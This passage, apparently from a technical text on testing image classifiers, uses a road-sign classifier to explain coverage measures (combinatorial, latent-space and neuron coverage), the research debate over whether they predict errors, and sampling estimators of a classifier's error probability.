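The no-entry sign in clear weather, for example, appears at dusk, 25 to 50 metres away and more than half hidden. Night and a distance over 50 metres occur together only once, for the speed-limit sign in clear weather.

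These 16 tests cover all 160 pairs, but only 160 of the 640 triples (25%) and 16 of the 1,024 full combinations (1.6%). A coverage percentage is therefore meaningless unless testers state what they counted.

Pairwise testing suits ordinary software because a fault that needs two particular values often appears whenever both are present. A classifier that is weak on snowy signs at dusk will still read some of them correctly, so one photograph may not reveal the weakness. Testers could take 29 photographs of each of the 16 combinations, or 464 in all. If the classifier misreads a tenth of the images in any one of those combinations, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error there. They would still learn nothing directly about the other 1,008 combinations.

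Some combinations are impossible. If nobody can read a sign more than 50 metres away in fog, the top right test in the grid has to be removed, which leaves nine other pairs uncovered. Two new tests can cover those nine, for a total of 17 tests covering 159 pairs. Coverage can't reach 100% if impossible pairs stay on the list. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) instead uses a relative measure, which compares the combinations of values present in natural inputs. For road signs, this could mean counting the combinations that occur in recorded traffic but are missing from the test set, so nobody has to decide which combinations are possible.

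Conditions that nobody thought to list are a bigger problem. The five conditions leave out stickers, dirt on the lens and electronic signs that flicker on camera. A photo of a nearby stop sign with a sticker, taken on a clear day, belongs to a cell that the tests have probably covered already. Coverage would stay at 100% even if the classifier misread every such sign. If testers add damage to the sign as a sixth condition with four values, the number of cells rises to 4,096, and a test set with one image in each of the old cells covers only 25% of the new ones.

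Gariel and colleagues expect developers to add requirements for further situations as they encounter them. Labellers, who look at every image anyway, could tick a box for "something unusual that is not on the list". If they tick it for 30 of 3,000 random images, unlisted conditions that people notice affect about 1% of use. However, the classifier may be sensitive to things that people don't notice, such as the way a new camera compresses its images.

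### Cells in a learned representation

Testers can let a neural network find the main ways in which images vary, instead of listing conditions themselves. Dividing up the pixel values directly would be infeasible. Byun and colleagues point out that there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible grey images of just 28 by 28 pixels.

A *variational autoencoder* consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the image from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes each number towards a standard bell curve, with most values between −3 and 3. Images that look alike tend to lie close together in the *latent space*, the space of all such lists. When Byun and colleagues compressed handwritten digits into two numbers each, some of the 4s and 9s ended up mixed together.

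*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) proposes dividing the range of each latent number into k equally probable sections and requiring a test in every combination of sections. Each combination is a cell, so κ latent numbers give k^κ cells. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, object that the count quickly becomes unmanageable. One of their autoencoders for CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour pictures, had 63 useful latent numbers. Dividing each into 20 sections would give on the order of 10⁸¹ cells.

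Their own method counts combinations of only a few latent numbers at a time:

1. Train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images.
2. Discard test images that are unlike the training images. The main filter briefly retrains the encoder on a single test image and measures how much the fit improves. A large improvement marks the image as unusual.
3. Encode the remaining images, and ignore any latent number that hardly varies from one image to another.
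4. Discard images that lie in very improbable parts of the latent space. In most of the experiments, the region that remained held 99.99% of the probability.
5. Cut the range of each latent number into equally probable intervals, and record which combinations of intervals the test images fall into. Coverage is the number of combinations met, divided by the number that are possible within the region.

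Dola and colleagues illustrate the method with dSprites, a set of artificial pictures that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The autoencoder used five latent numbers, each divided into four intervals, for a total of 20. One of the four test pictures was completely black, so the filter removed it. The other three covered 11 of the 20 intervals, a coverage of 55%. The decoder then produced two new pictures that covered the remaining nine intervals.

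The main experiments divided each latent number's range into 20 intervals and counted combinations of intervals for three latent numbers at a time. With six latent numbers, there are at most 160,000 combinations. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered 59% of them. The left-leaning digits alone covered 36%, and the right-leaning digits alone covered 33%.

These figures suggest that coverage reflects variety, but the smaller sets also contained fewer images. Dola and colleagues separated the two effects using dSprites, where they knew the shape, size, position and rotation in every picture. In one comparison, the test pictures showed shapes in the two smallest sizes and covered about 61% of combinations. Adding about 12,000 pictures in a third size raised coverage to 71%, while adding about 221,000 more in the original two sizes raised it only to 63%. In 585 of 750 such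 comparisons, adding pictures with new features increased coverage more than adding a much larger number of similar pictures. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

The evidence that higher coverage finds more errors is weaker than it looks. The researchers built series of 20 test sets, each containing the previous set plus the images from one more interval. They report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But adding images can't reduce either coverage or the number of errors, so a correlation close to 1 is almost guaranteed. A better experiment would compare test sets of equal size.

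The coverage figure also depends on the settings. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that none of the standard test sets would cover more than 80%, which left room for improvement in their other experiments. They got different percentages when they measured the same random test sets with different autoencoders. A coverage of 59% is therefore useful only for comparing test sets under the same settings, and a certifier could not sensibly demand "at least 90%" without also specifying the autoencoder.

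According to *TEASMA* (2023), which presents a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, the filter in step 2 makes coverage more accurate, because measures based on the activity of neurons inside the classifier also count unrealistic images. But the filter compares images with the training set, which may lack things that the classifier will meet in use. If the training images contain no snow, the filter may discard the first snowy signs as unusual, and coverage will look complete without them. Testers should therefore look at the discarded images. The filter also takes most of the computing time. It took over two hours for 10,000 handwritten digits, while everything else took seconds. A faster filter reduced the total time for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes.

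Latent numbers also don't have to correspond to anything a person could name, so a tester who learns that no image combines interval 17 of one number with interval 2 of another can't tell a photographer what to look for. The decoder can generate an image instead. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) create whole test sets this way and can target rare combinations. They report more varied tests than existing methods produce, but people still have to check that the images are valid. Small details are also easily lost. For an experiment with ImageNet, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to speed up the autoencoder's training, and at that size the number on a distant speed-limit sign would disappear.

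Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, use the features that the classifier computes in its last layer. They measure whether each class has an equal share of the test images, how many images lie near the centre of their class, and how many lie near the boundary with each other class. On test sets that they had rebalanced by these measures, the accuracy of some well-known networks fell by more than 70%. Some of this fall is expected, because the classifier is most likely to misclassify images near a boundary. Such a test set is good for finding errors but not for estimating λ.

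### Cells small enough to share one label

If every image in a cell has the same correct label, a person needs to label only one of them. Testers can then use that label to check the classifier's answers on thousands of other images in the cell. To do this, they need to know how small a cell must be for all its images to share a correct label.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a set of classes *r-separated* if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the classes are r-separated, a cell that spans less than 2r in every pixel value cannot contain real images from different classes.

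To estimate r, testers take each labelled image and find the closest image that has a different label. The smallest of these distances is the estimate of 2r. Yang and colleagues did this for the training images of four datasets and compared the results with the size of the alterations that researchers typically use in adversarial attacks:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Implied r | Typical alteration |
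|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

In all four, r is larger than the typical alteration. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and resistant to such alterations by choosing the class with the closest real image. This works because an image altered by less than r is still within r of its original and more than r from every image of another class. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses the distance between classes to test how well classifiers cope with corrupted images.

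The estimate of r is optimistic because it comes from a sample, and adding labelled images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the datasets and not the full distribution behind them, although they expect very close pairs to be rare.

The estimate is also sensitive to labelling mistakes, because a single image that appears twice with different labels reduces the distance to zero. This happened in two of the datasets. For SVHN, the table leaves out three of 73,257 images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Removing plain mistakes is reasonable, but if two labellers read the same image of a distant sign as 30 and 80, the image may be ambiguous, and deleting it would make the two classes look further apart than they are.

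The number of cells is a more serious obstacle because it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of d dimensions into m intervals makes mᵈ cells. For MNIST, two intervals per pixel are enough, since each would be 0.5 wide and the classes are 0.737 apart. An image has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. CIFAR-10 needs five intervals for each of its 3,072 colour values, which makes about 10²¹⁴⁷ cells. A sign image has 12,288 values, and even two intervals for each would make about 10³⁶⁹⁹ cells.

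Almost all of these cells contain only noise. Even realistic images hardly ever share a cell, because shifting a photograph by one pixel puts it in a different one. Three thousand labelled images would occupy about 3,000 cells, and the next image from the road would almost certainly fall into a new one.

Using a latent space with ten dimensions and five intervals in each reduces the number of cells to about 9.8 million. Testers then have to estimate r again from the latent numbers, because the encoder may place images with different labels close together, as it did with the 4s and 9s. If the new r is half as large as they hoped, they need twice as many intervals in each dimension, and therefore 1,024 times as many cells.

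A classifier may label some images in a cell correctly and others incorrectly, even when they all have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues build their reliability model on small cells whose images share a correct label, and estimate how often the classifier errs in each.

### From the share of cells to the share of use

Suppose testers have covered 973 of the 1,024 combinations of sign, weather, light, distance and hidden part, or 95%. In this figure, a stop sign half hidden in fog at night counts as much as one in plain view at noon. But in the operational profile, 90% of images show a sign in clear light. If those are the daytime images in clear weather with nothing hidden, they fall in only 4 × 4 = 16 cells, one for each combination of sign type and distance.

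| What the tests cover | Share of cells | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 16 everyday cells | 1.6% | 90% |
| All but 51 cells that each occur once in a million images | 95% | 99.995% |
| All but the 16 everyday cells and 35 others | 95% | At most 10% |

The last row is an extreme case, but a team that sets out to collect difficult images could come close to it. Testing many different cells helps testers find weaknesses, but to estimate λ they need to know how much of the classifier's use falls into cells they haven't tested.

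Testers can use a recording of ordinary driving to estimate how many of the images a classifier meets in use fall into cells without a test. If 200 of 10,000 recorded images do, the estimate is about 2%. This works only if the testers chose their tests without looking at the recording. If they used it to pick at least one test for every cell that appears there, no recorded image can fall outside the tested cells, although future images still can.

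A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 covers this second case. Let n be the number of recorded images and N₁ the number of cells that appear exactly once among them. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next image falls into a cell not yet met is

N₁ / n

If 120 cells each contain exactly one of the 10,000 recorded images, the probability that the next image falls into an empty cell is about 1.2%, give or take a few tenths of a percentage point. The estimate comes from removing each recorded image in turn and treating it as the next one to arrive. It would fall into an empty cell only if no other image shared its cell, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 images.

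For this calculation, testers need to know which cell each image belongs to, but they don't have to check the classifier's answers. For latent cells, the encoder can assign the images automatically. The images must be independent. Thirty frames of one rare sign would take its cell out of N₁ and make the estimate too low, so testers should count all the frames from one passing of a sign as a single image.

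The estimate also depends on how finely testers have divided the images. Merging rare cells lowers it, and with a single cell for all images it would be zero. A sign with a sticker counts as familiar if stickers are not among the conditions used to divide the images. Testers should decide how to divide the images before they count, or they will be tempted to merge cells until the result looks good.

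The 1.2% of images that fall in unmet cells could alone invalidate a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 images. If the classifier misread a tenth of them, those errors would add 0.0012 to λ, which is above the limit of 0.001.

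## Coverage measured inside the network, and whether it predicts errors

The cells described so far group images by what they show or by how an encoder compresses them. Testers with access to the classifier's weights can also record the network's internal activity and measure how much of the network their images exercise.

The idea of coverage comes from program testing. A line of code that no test has executed could contain any mistake, so testers measure the share of statements or branches that their tests reach. According to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), one standard for critical software requires 100% statement coverage at two of its levels.

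Line coverage reveals almost nothing about a classifier, because nearly every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. But each unit, or *neuron*, in a typical network outputs zero for some images and a positive number for others, somewhat like a branch that a program takes or skips. If tests should execute every branch of a program, perhaps they should also activate every neuron, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines.

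Most of these measures need no reference labels. If they predicted errors, testers could tell whether a set of images was good enough before paying anyone to label it.

### What the criteria count

Suppose one layer of the sign classifier has only three neurons, A, B and C, and each one's output ranged from 0 to 4 on the training images. Testers record the outputs for three test images:

| Test image | A | B | C |
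|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop sign, clear light | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2. Stop sign, rain | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3. Speed limit, snow | 0.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

*Neuron coverage*, the measure from *DeepXplore*, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. With a threshold of 0, images 1 and 2 activate A and C, so coverage is 67%. Image 3 also activates B, which raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 3, C no longer counts and coverage drops back to 67%. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example with a larger drop, from 67% to 17%, when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

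Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures. One of them, *k-multisection coverage*, divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test images reach. With k = 4, the toy layer has 12 sections. A's outputs fall in two of them (3.5 in the top section, 0.5 and 0.3 in the bottom one), C's outputs fall in two, and B's zeros fall in one, so coverage is 5/12, or 42%. B's output of 4.6 does not count because it lies outside B's training range.

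*Neuron boundary coverage* counts those outliers. Each neuron has one outer region above its training range and one below, so the layer has six. Image 3 reaches one of them, for a coverage of 17%. Coverage cannot exceed 50% here because these neurons cannot output values below zero. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the three upper regions, so it is 33%.

Sun and colleagues borrowed a stricter rule from program testing, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In their version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two test images cover the pair if both neurons switch on or off between the images and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does. Suppose a neuron D in the next layer is off for images 1 and 2 and on for image 3. Between images 2 and 3, D switches and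 B is the only neuron in the first layer that switches, so these images cover the pair B–D. The pairs A–D and C–D remain uncovered because A and C are on in all three images.

Sun and colleagues call this sign-sign coverage. They define three more criteria that replace one or both switches with a sufficiently large change in value. They argue that their criteria are stronger than those that look at neurons one at a time. The criteria are also much easier to satisfy than testing every pattern of active neurons, because two successive layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 pairs, while a single layer of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

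*Surprise adequacy*, from Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, gives every image its own score. The score measures how far the network's response to the image differs from its responses to the training images. One version estimates how densely the training outputs lie around the new image's outputs and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so rarer outputs score higher. The other version uses distances:

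1. Find the training image with the most similar neuron outputs among those to which the classifier gives the same label as the new image. Call the distance between the two sets of outputs a.
2. From that training image, find the closest training image to which the classifier gives a different label. Call this distance b.
3. The surprise is a / b.

Suppose the classifier labels image 3 "speed limit 50", and the nearest training image with that label has outputs (0.3, 1.6, 1.2). Only B differs, by 3.0, so a = 3.0. If the nearest training image with another label is 2.0 away from the first, the surprise is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5. To measure *surprise coverage*, testers set an upper limit, say 2, and divide the range up to it into equal intervals, say four. If images 1 and 2 score 0.25 and 0.4, the three scores fall into two of the four intervals, so coverage is 50%. The limit is necessary because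 surprise has no maximum. A picture of a traffic sign might score very high on an animal classifier, but it would be a useless test.

*Neural Coverage*, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no thresholds or intervals. It measures how widely the outputs vary and how strongly the neurons vary together. For each pair of neurons, testers multiply their deviations from their means and average the products over the test images, which gives the *covariance*. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. In the toy layer, the variances are 2.14 for A, 4.70 for B and 0.31 for C, and the covariances are −1.74 for A and B, −0.20 for A and C, and −0.82 for B and C. NLC ignores the signs and averages all nine entries of the covariance matrix, where each covariance between different neurons appears twice:

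(2.14 + 4.70 + 0.31 + 2 × (1.74 + 0.20 + 0.82)) / 9 ≈ 1.41

The scores of all layers added together give the NLC of the network.

### How few images fill the simplest measure

Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments in which 25 random test inputs activated close to 100% of a network's neurons. They also found errors after neuron coverage had reached 100%. Because 25 images can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum, testers cannot use it to judge whether 3,000 images are enough.

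Neuron coverage doesn't always rise so quickly. In *DeepXplore*, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks for handwritten digits, while the complete test set for a malware detector reached 100%. Different activation thresholds and network designs probably explain much of the difference between these results. A required percentage is therefore hard to defend, because a developer could meet it by lowering the threshold.

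Dividing each neuron's range more finely solves the problem of early saturation, but it can leave natural images very sparse in the divided space. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) report this from a preliminary exploration in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, and they find that adversarial examples occur throughout the space. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them in covered and uncovered regions alike. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier work credited coverage with finding errors that the adversarial search had found.

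### Studies that compared coverage with robustness and errors

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the largest early test of the idea in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or on CIFAR-10's small colour pictures, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples. This gave them 100 networks, for which they calculated 25 measures, including eight kinds of coverage and two kinds of robustness. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

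The CLEVER score, a measure of robustness, estimates how much someone can alter an image before its label might change. Dong and colleagues found Kendall rank correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 for neuron coverage and the CLEVER score. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation between a coverage measure and the CLEVER score was weak and was for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

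Dong and colleagues also checked whether networks became more robust when the new images added more coverage. They found no correlation between the two changes, except in one case where it was negative. They tentatively suggest that this is because fixing a bug in a program leaves the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining may produce a rather different network.

However, the main comparison used the same test images for every network, so it shows that networks with higher coverage are not more robust. Testers instead have one network and want to compare different sets of images. Robustness to deliberate alterations also differs from λ, the error probability on ordinary images.

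Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer to the testers' situation by generating different test sets for the same network. They started with two standard attacks that alter an image until a network misreads it, and added a term to each attack's objective that rewards activating more neurons. By varying this reward and other settings, they created 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They then looked at whether test sets with higher neuron coverage contained more successful attacks, more natural-looking images and a more even spread of predicted labels. For each property they report 64 results:

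| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 | 29 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 | 19 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 | 21 | 40 |

Increasing neuron coverage usually did not improve the test sets and often made them worse. The labels were uneven partly because images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to favour those classes. For the sign classifier, such a search might produce many "no entry" signs simply because they activate many neurons.

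Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not claim it is useless. The errors they counted were successful attacks, so their study, too, does not show whether coverage predicts errors on ordinary photographs.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied that question in 2021 with four datasets and five networks, comparing test sets of natural images of equal size. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, since twenty misread photographs of snowy signs may have a single cause. They found no correlation between the coverage criteria and the number of faults.

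*Geometric diversity* did much better, although it does not use the classifier under test. A separate network, VGG-16, turns each image into a list of features, which can be drawn as an arrow from a common point. Geometric diversity is the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two images with arrows of length 1, this is the squared area of a parallelogram. It equals 1 if the arrows are at right angles, 0.36 if they point in fairly similar directions, such as (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and 0 if the images are duplicates. More diverse test sets tended to reveal more faults, and diversity was faster to calculate than coverage.

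The method requires a test set with fewer images than there are features, and testers have to remove duplicates first. A very diverse test set also gives a misleading estimate of λ, as do other test sets chosen to find errors.

### Why the early evidence looked better

Ma and colleagues supported their coverage criteria with an experiment on two datasets and five networks. They generated adversarial examples with four attack methods and added them to the original test images, which increased coverage. They took this as a sign that higher coverage could mean a better chance of finding defects. Other researchers validated their own criteria in much the same way.

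The flaw is that the alterations in adversarial examples both cause misclassification and push the classifier's neurons to values that are unusual for ordinary test images. Coverage responds only to the neuron values. In the toy layer, B's output of 4.6 raises boundary coverage whether or not the classifier reads the snowy speed-limit sign correctly.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite several studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and misclassified images when the test set included adversarial examples, but no significant correlation when all its images were natural. Suppose testers have 3,000 ordinary photographs of signs that reach 60% coverage, and adding 1,000 adversarial examples raises it to 70%. Errors and coverage have risen together, but only because the testers chose to add images that the classifier misreads. That result gives no reason to expect that, between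 two sets of 3,000 ordinary photographs, a set with 15 misread images will have higher coverage than a set with five.

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects when they tested NLC. They made adversarial alterations to 1,000 test images that produced unusual neuron values but did not change the classifier's answers. Because the alterations added no errors, the researchers expected these images to score lower than the full set of 10,000 ordinary test images. Of the criteria they compared, only NLC gave the altered images the lower score. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the alterations and not to errors.

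### Finer criteria and the dispute over NLC

Defenders of internal coverage accept much of this criticism of the early measures but argue that better ones can avoid it. Kim, Feldt and Yoo complained in 2018 that evaluations concentrated on adversarial examples and did little to guide testing. They argued that surprise adequacy is more useful because it scores individual images against the training data. But much of their evidence also came from adversarial examples. A detector using surprise scores reached up to 100% on MNIST and 94.5% on CIFAR-10 in separating adversarial images from ordinary ones, where random guessing would reach 50%. Choosing retraining images with a wide range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the parts of the network that matter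 most to its decisions, and its evaluation also used adversarial examples.

NLC was meant to fix the earlier criteria's faults by design. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements, such as describing a neuron's continuous output without cutting it into sections, and NLC was the only criterion to meet all eight. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reply that it lacks more basic properties. (Two of these five critics, Kim and Yoo, had also proposed surprise adequacy, a rival measure.)

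Their main objection is that variance violates *monotonicity*, the rule that adding a test must never lower coverage. Statement coverage follows this rule because a statement stays covered once any test has executed it. But if two images give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and chose to update NLC only when a new image increases it. As a result, the score depends on the order of the images, and a tester could raise it by rearranging them. If the ±10 images come first, the score is 100 and the ±5 images don't change it. If the ±5 images come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest and highest NLC differed by 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.5% to 10.4%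 on ImageNet.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. It adds up the layers, so those with large outputs dominate the total. In the critics' experiments, the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Averaging the covariances also loses information. Consider two layers of three neurons in which every variance is 4. In the first layer, the covariance is 1 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 2 and 3, and 0 between neurons 1 and 3. In the second, it is 2 between neurons 1 and 3 and 0 for the other pairs. NLC is 16/9 for both layers. The critics suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They admit that this would not solve the problems with order and stopping.

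Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute the experiment with harmless adversarial alterations. Even if such alterations leave the classifier's answers unchanged, they can push images closer to the point where it would change its answer, which may make them useful tests. They created 101 deliberately faulty versions of networks, of which the original images exposed 44 and the altered images 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, although the difference is too small to show that they are better.

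The order problem rules out a safety requirement such as "NLC of at least 50". It matters less if NLC is used only to measure how varied a network's responses are, since such a measure should fall when the new images are more ordinary than the old ones. But then NLC isn't coverage as program testers use the word.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a problem with every criterion of this kind, which a better formula would not solve. Neurons respond to features that the network learned in training. High coverage suggests that the test images contain many of those features, but it may only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set. As with latent cells, coverage could then look complete even if no test image shows snow. Similarly, branch coverage cannot detect a branch that is missing from a program.

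### Uses that remain reasonable

Internal coverage can still help a program generate varied tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues criticise how Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets, but they consider the separate experiment on guiding test generation properly designed. However, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator, with a simpler, standard attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found DeepHunter less effective, and retraining with its images raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks. Testers who mainly want adversarial examples are therefore better off searching for them directly.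 Those who want variety can use coverage as one objective among several, provided that people check the generated images.

Internal measures can also reveal differences between a test set and real use. Suppose neuron B exceeds 4 in 2% of recorded road images but never does so in the test set. Testers can look at those road images and may find that most show snow. This comparison needs no target percentage, and no labels until the testers decide which images to add. It works best alongside a check of named conditions such as weather and distance. Yan et al. (2020) likewise found that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other.

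Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures tied to a network's structure can take a lot of resources because developers retrain so often. Each retraining may completely change what a neuron responds to, so testers have to measure again, whereas a list of weather conditions to test stays the same.

None of these measures can replace labelled images for estimating λ. Scores for individual images, such as surprise, may be more useful because testers can calculate them for every unlabelled photograph and use them to choose which ones people should label.

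## Choosing which images to label and computing the error probability

Testers can record far more road images than they can pay people to label. Suppose they have a pool of N unlabelled images that represents the operational profile, and a budget to label n of them. They need a rule for choosing the n images and an *estimator*, a formula that estimates λ from the labels. An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over all the samples the rule could produce equals the true λ. The estimate from any single sample can still differ from λ, and the *standard error* measures how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to the next.

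The choice of rule matters because testers know something about every image before anyone labels it. They may know whether the car's wipers were on, and they know the classifier's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the label it chose. Statisticians call these *auxiliary variables*, and the surprise scores from the previous section are another example.

### Simple random sampling

In simple random sampling, every image in the pool has the same chance of selection. The estimator is the share of labelled images that the classifier got wrong, and its standard error is

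√(λ(1 − λ) / n)

Suppose an early version of the sign classifier misreads 0.2% of images in clear light, 5% in rain or at dusk, and 40% in snow, in glare or with part of the sign hidden. These conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of use, so

λ = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0103

or 1.03%. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points, nearly a third of the quantity that the testers want to measure. A typical sample contains only about ten errors. Halving the standard error would take 4,000 labels.

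Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare, because people spend most of their labelling time confirming correct answers. But it needs no auxiliary variable, so a classifier's overconfidence cannot affect which images are chosen.

### Giving each stratum its own share of the labels

In stratified sampling, testers divide the pool into groups called *strata*, using something they know about every image. They decide how many labels each stratum gets and choose images at random within it. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the pool, and people find eₕ errors among its nₕ labelled images, the estimator is

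λ̂ = Σ Wₕ × eₕ / nₕ

The simplest choice is proportional allocation, which here gives the three strata 900, 90 and 10 labels. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* explains why this helps. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is the average variance within the strata (0.0085 in the example) plus the variance between their error rates (0.0017). Proportional allocation removes the second part because it fixes the number of snowy images in the sample. The standard error falls to 0.29 percentage points.

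*Neyman allocation* gives more labels to strata that are large or whose results vary a lot. If pₕ is the error rate in stratum h, its share of the labels is proportional to

Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

This product is 0.0402, 0.0196 and 0.0049 for the three strata, so the strata get 621, 303 and 76 of the 1,000 labels. The standard error is then 0.20 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 2,430 labels to match it.

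The formula is hard to apply because it requires the error rates that the testers are trying to find. The table shows what happens if they guess these rates wrongly.

| Allocation of 1,000 labels | Clear | Rain or dusk | Snow, glare, hidden | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.32 |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.25 |
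| Neyman, true rates | 621 | 303 | 76 | 0.20 |
| Neyman, guessing 0.1%, 1% and 10% | 704 | 222 | 74 | 0.21 |
| Neyman, guessing 0.001%, 5% and 40% | 104 | 717 | 179 | 0.40 |

The fifth row uses guesses that are two to five times too low, yet the result is almost as good as with the true rates. The last row is worse than random sampling because the testers assumed that the classifier was nearly perfect in clear light and labelled very few clear-light images. Guessing too high is much safer. If they had guessed a clear-light rate of 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the standard error would have been 0.21 points. A small pilot sample can't show whether a guess is far too low, because 100 clear-light images will probably contain no errors whether the true rate is 0.2% or 0.001%.

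Even with the right allocation, the 621 clear-light images are expected to contain only about one error, and in 29% of samples they contain none. The usual formula then estimates both the error rate and the variance of that stratum as zero, and the testers would report a standard error of about 0.13 points instead of 0.20. The normal approximation behind "plus or minus two standard errors" is therefore unsafe. An exact bound reflects the uncertainty better. With no errors in 621 images, the clear-light error rate could still be as high as 0.48% at 95% confidence, which would contribute 0.43 points to λ.

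The weights also need evidence. If snow, glare and hidden signs make up 1.5% of use instead of 1%, and clear light makes up correspondingly less, λ rises by 0.20 percentage points, which is as large as its standard error.

### Drawing doubtful images more often

Testers can also give each image its own probability of selection. Let χᵢ be an auxiliary variable for image i that is higher when an error is more likely, such as one minus the classifier's confidence. They then proceed as follows:

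1. Divide each χᵢ by the total for the pool. The result is the image's selection probability, πᵢ.
2. Draw n images with these probabilities, returning each image to the pool after drawing it.
3. Have people label the images, and set zᵢ to 1 if the classifier was wrong and to 0 if it was right.
4. Calculate the *Hansen-Hurwitz estimator*, λ̂ = (1 / nN) Σ zᵢ / πᵢ.

Dividing by πᵢ corrects for selecting doubtful images more often. If all the probabilities are equal, each is 1/N and the formula becomes the ordinary share of errors.

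Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 9,000 confident ones with χ = 0.01 and 1,000 doubtful ones with χ = 0.21. The χ values add up to 300, and the doubtful images contribute 210 of that, so each draw has a 70% chance of picking a doubtful image. The classifier misclassifies 100 of the doubtful images and nine of the confident ones, which makes λ 1.09%. With 200 labels, the testers can expect to find about 14 errors, compared with two under random sampling. The standard error is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.73 under random sampling.

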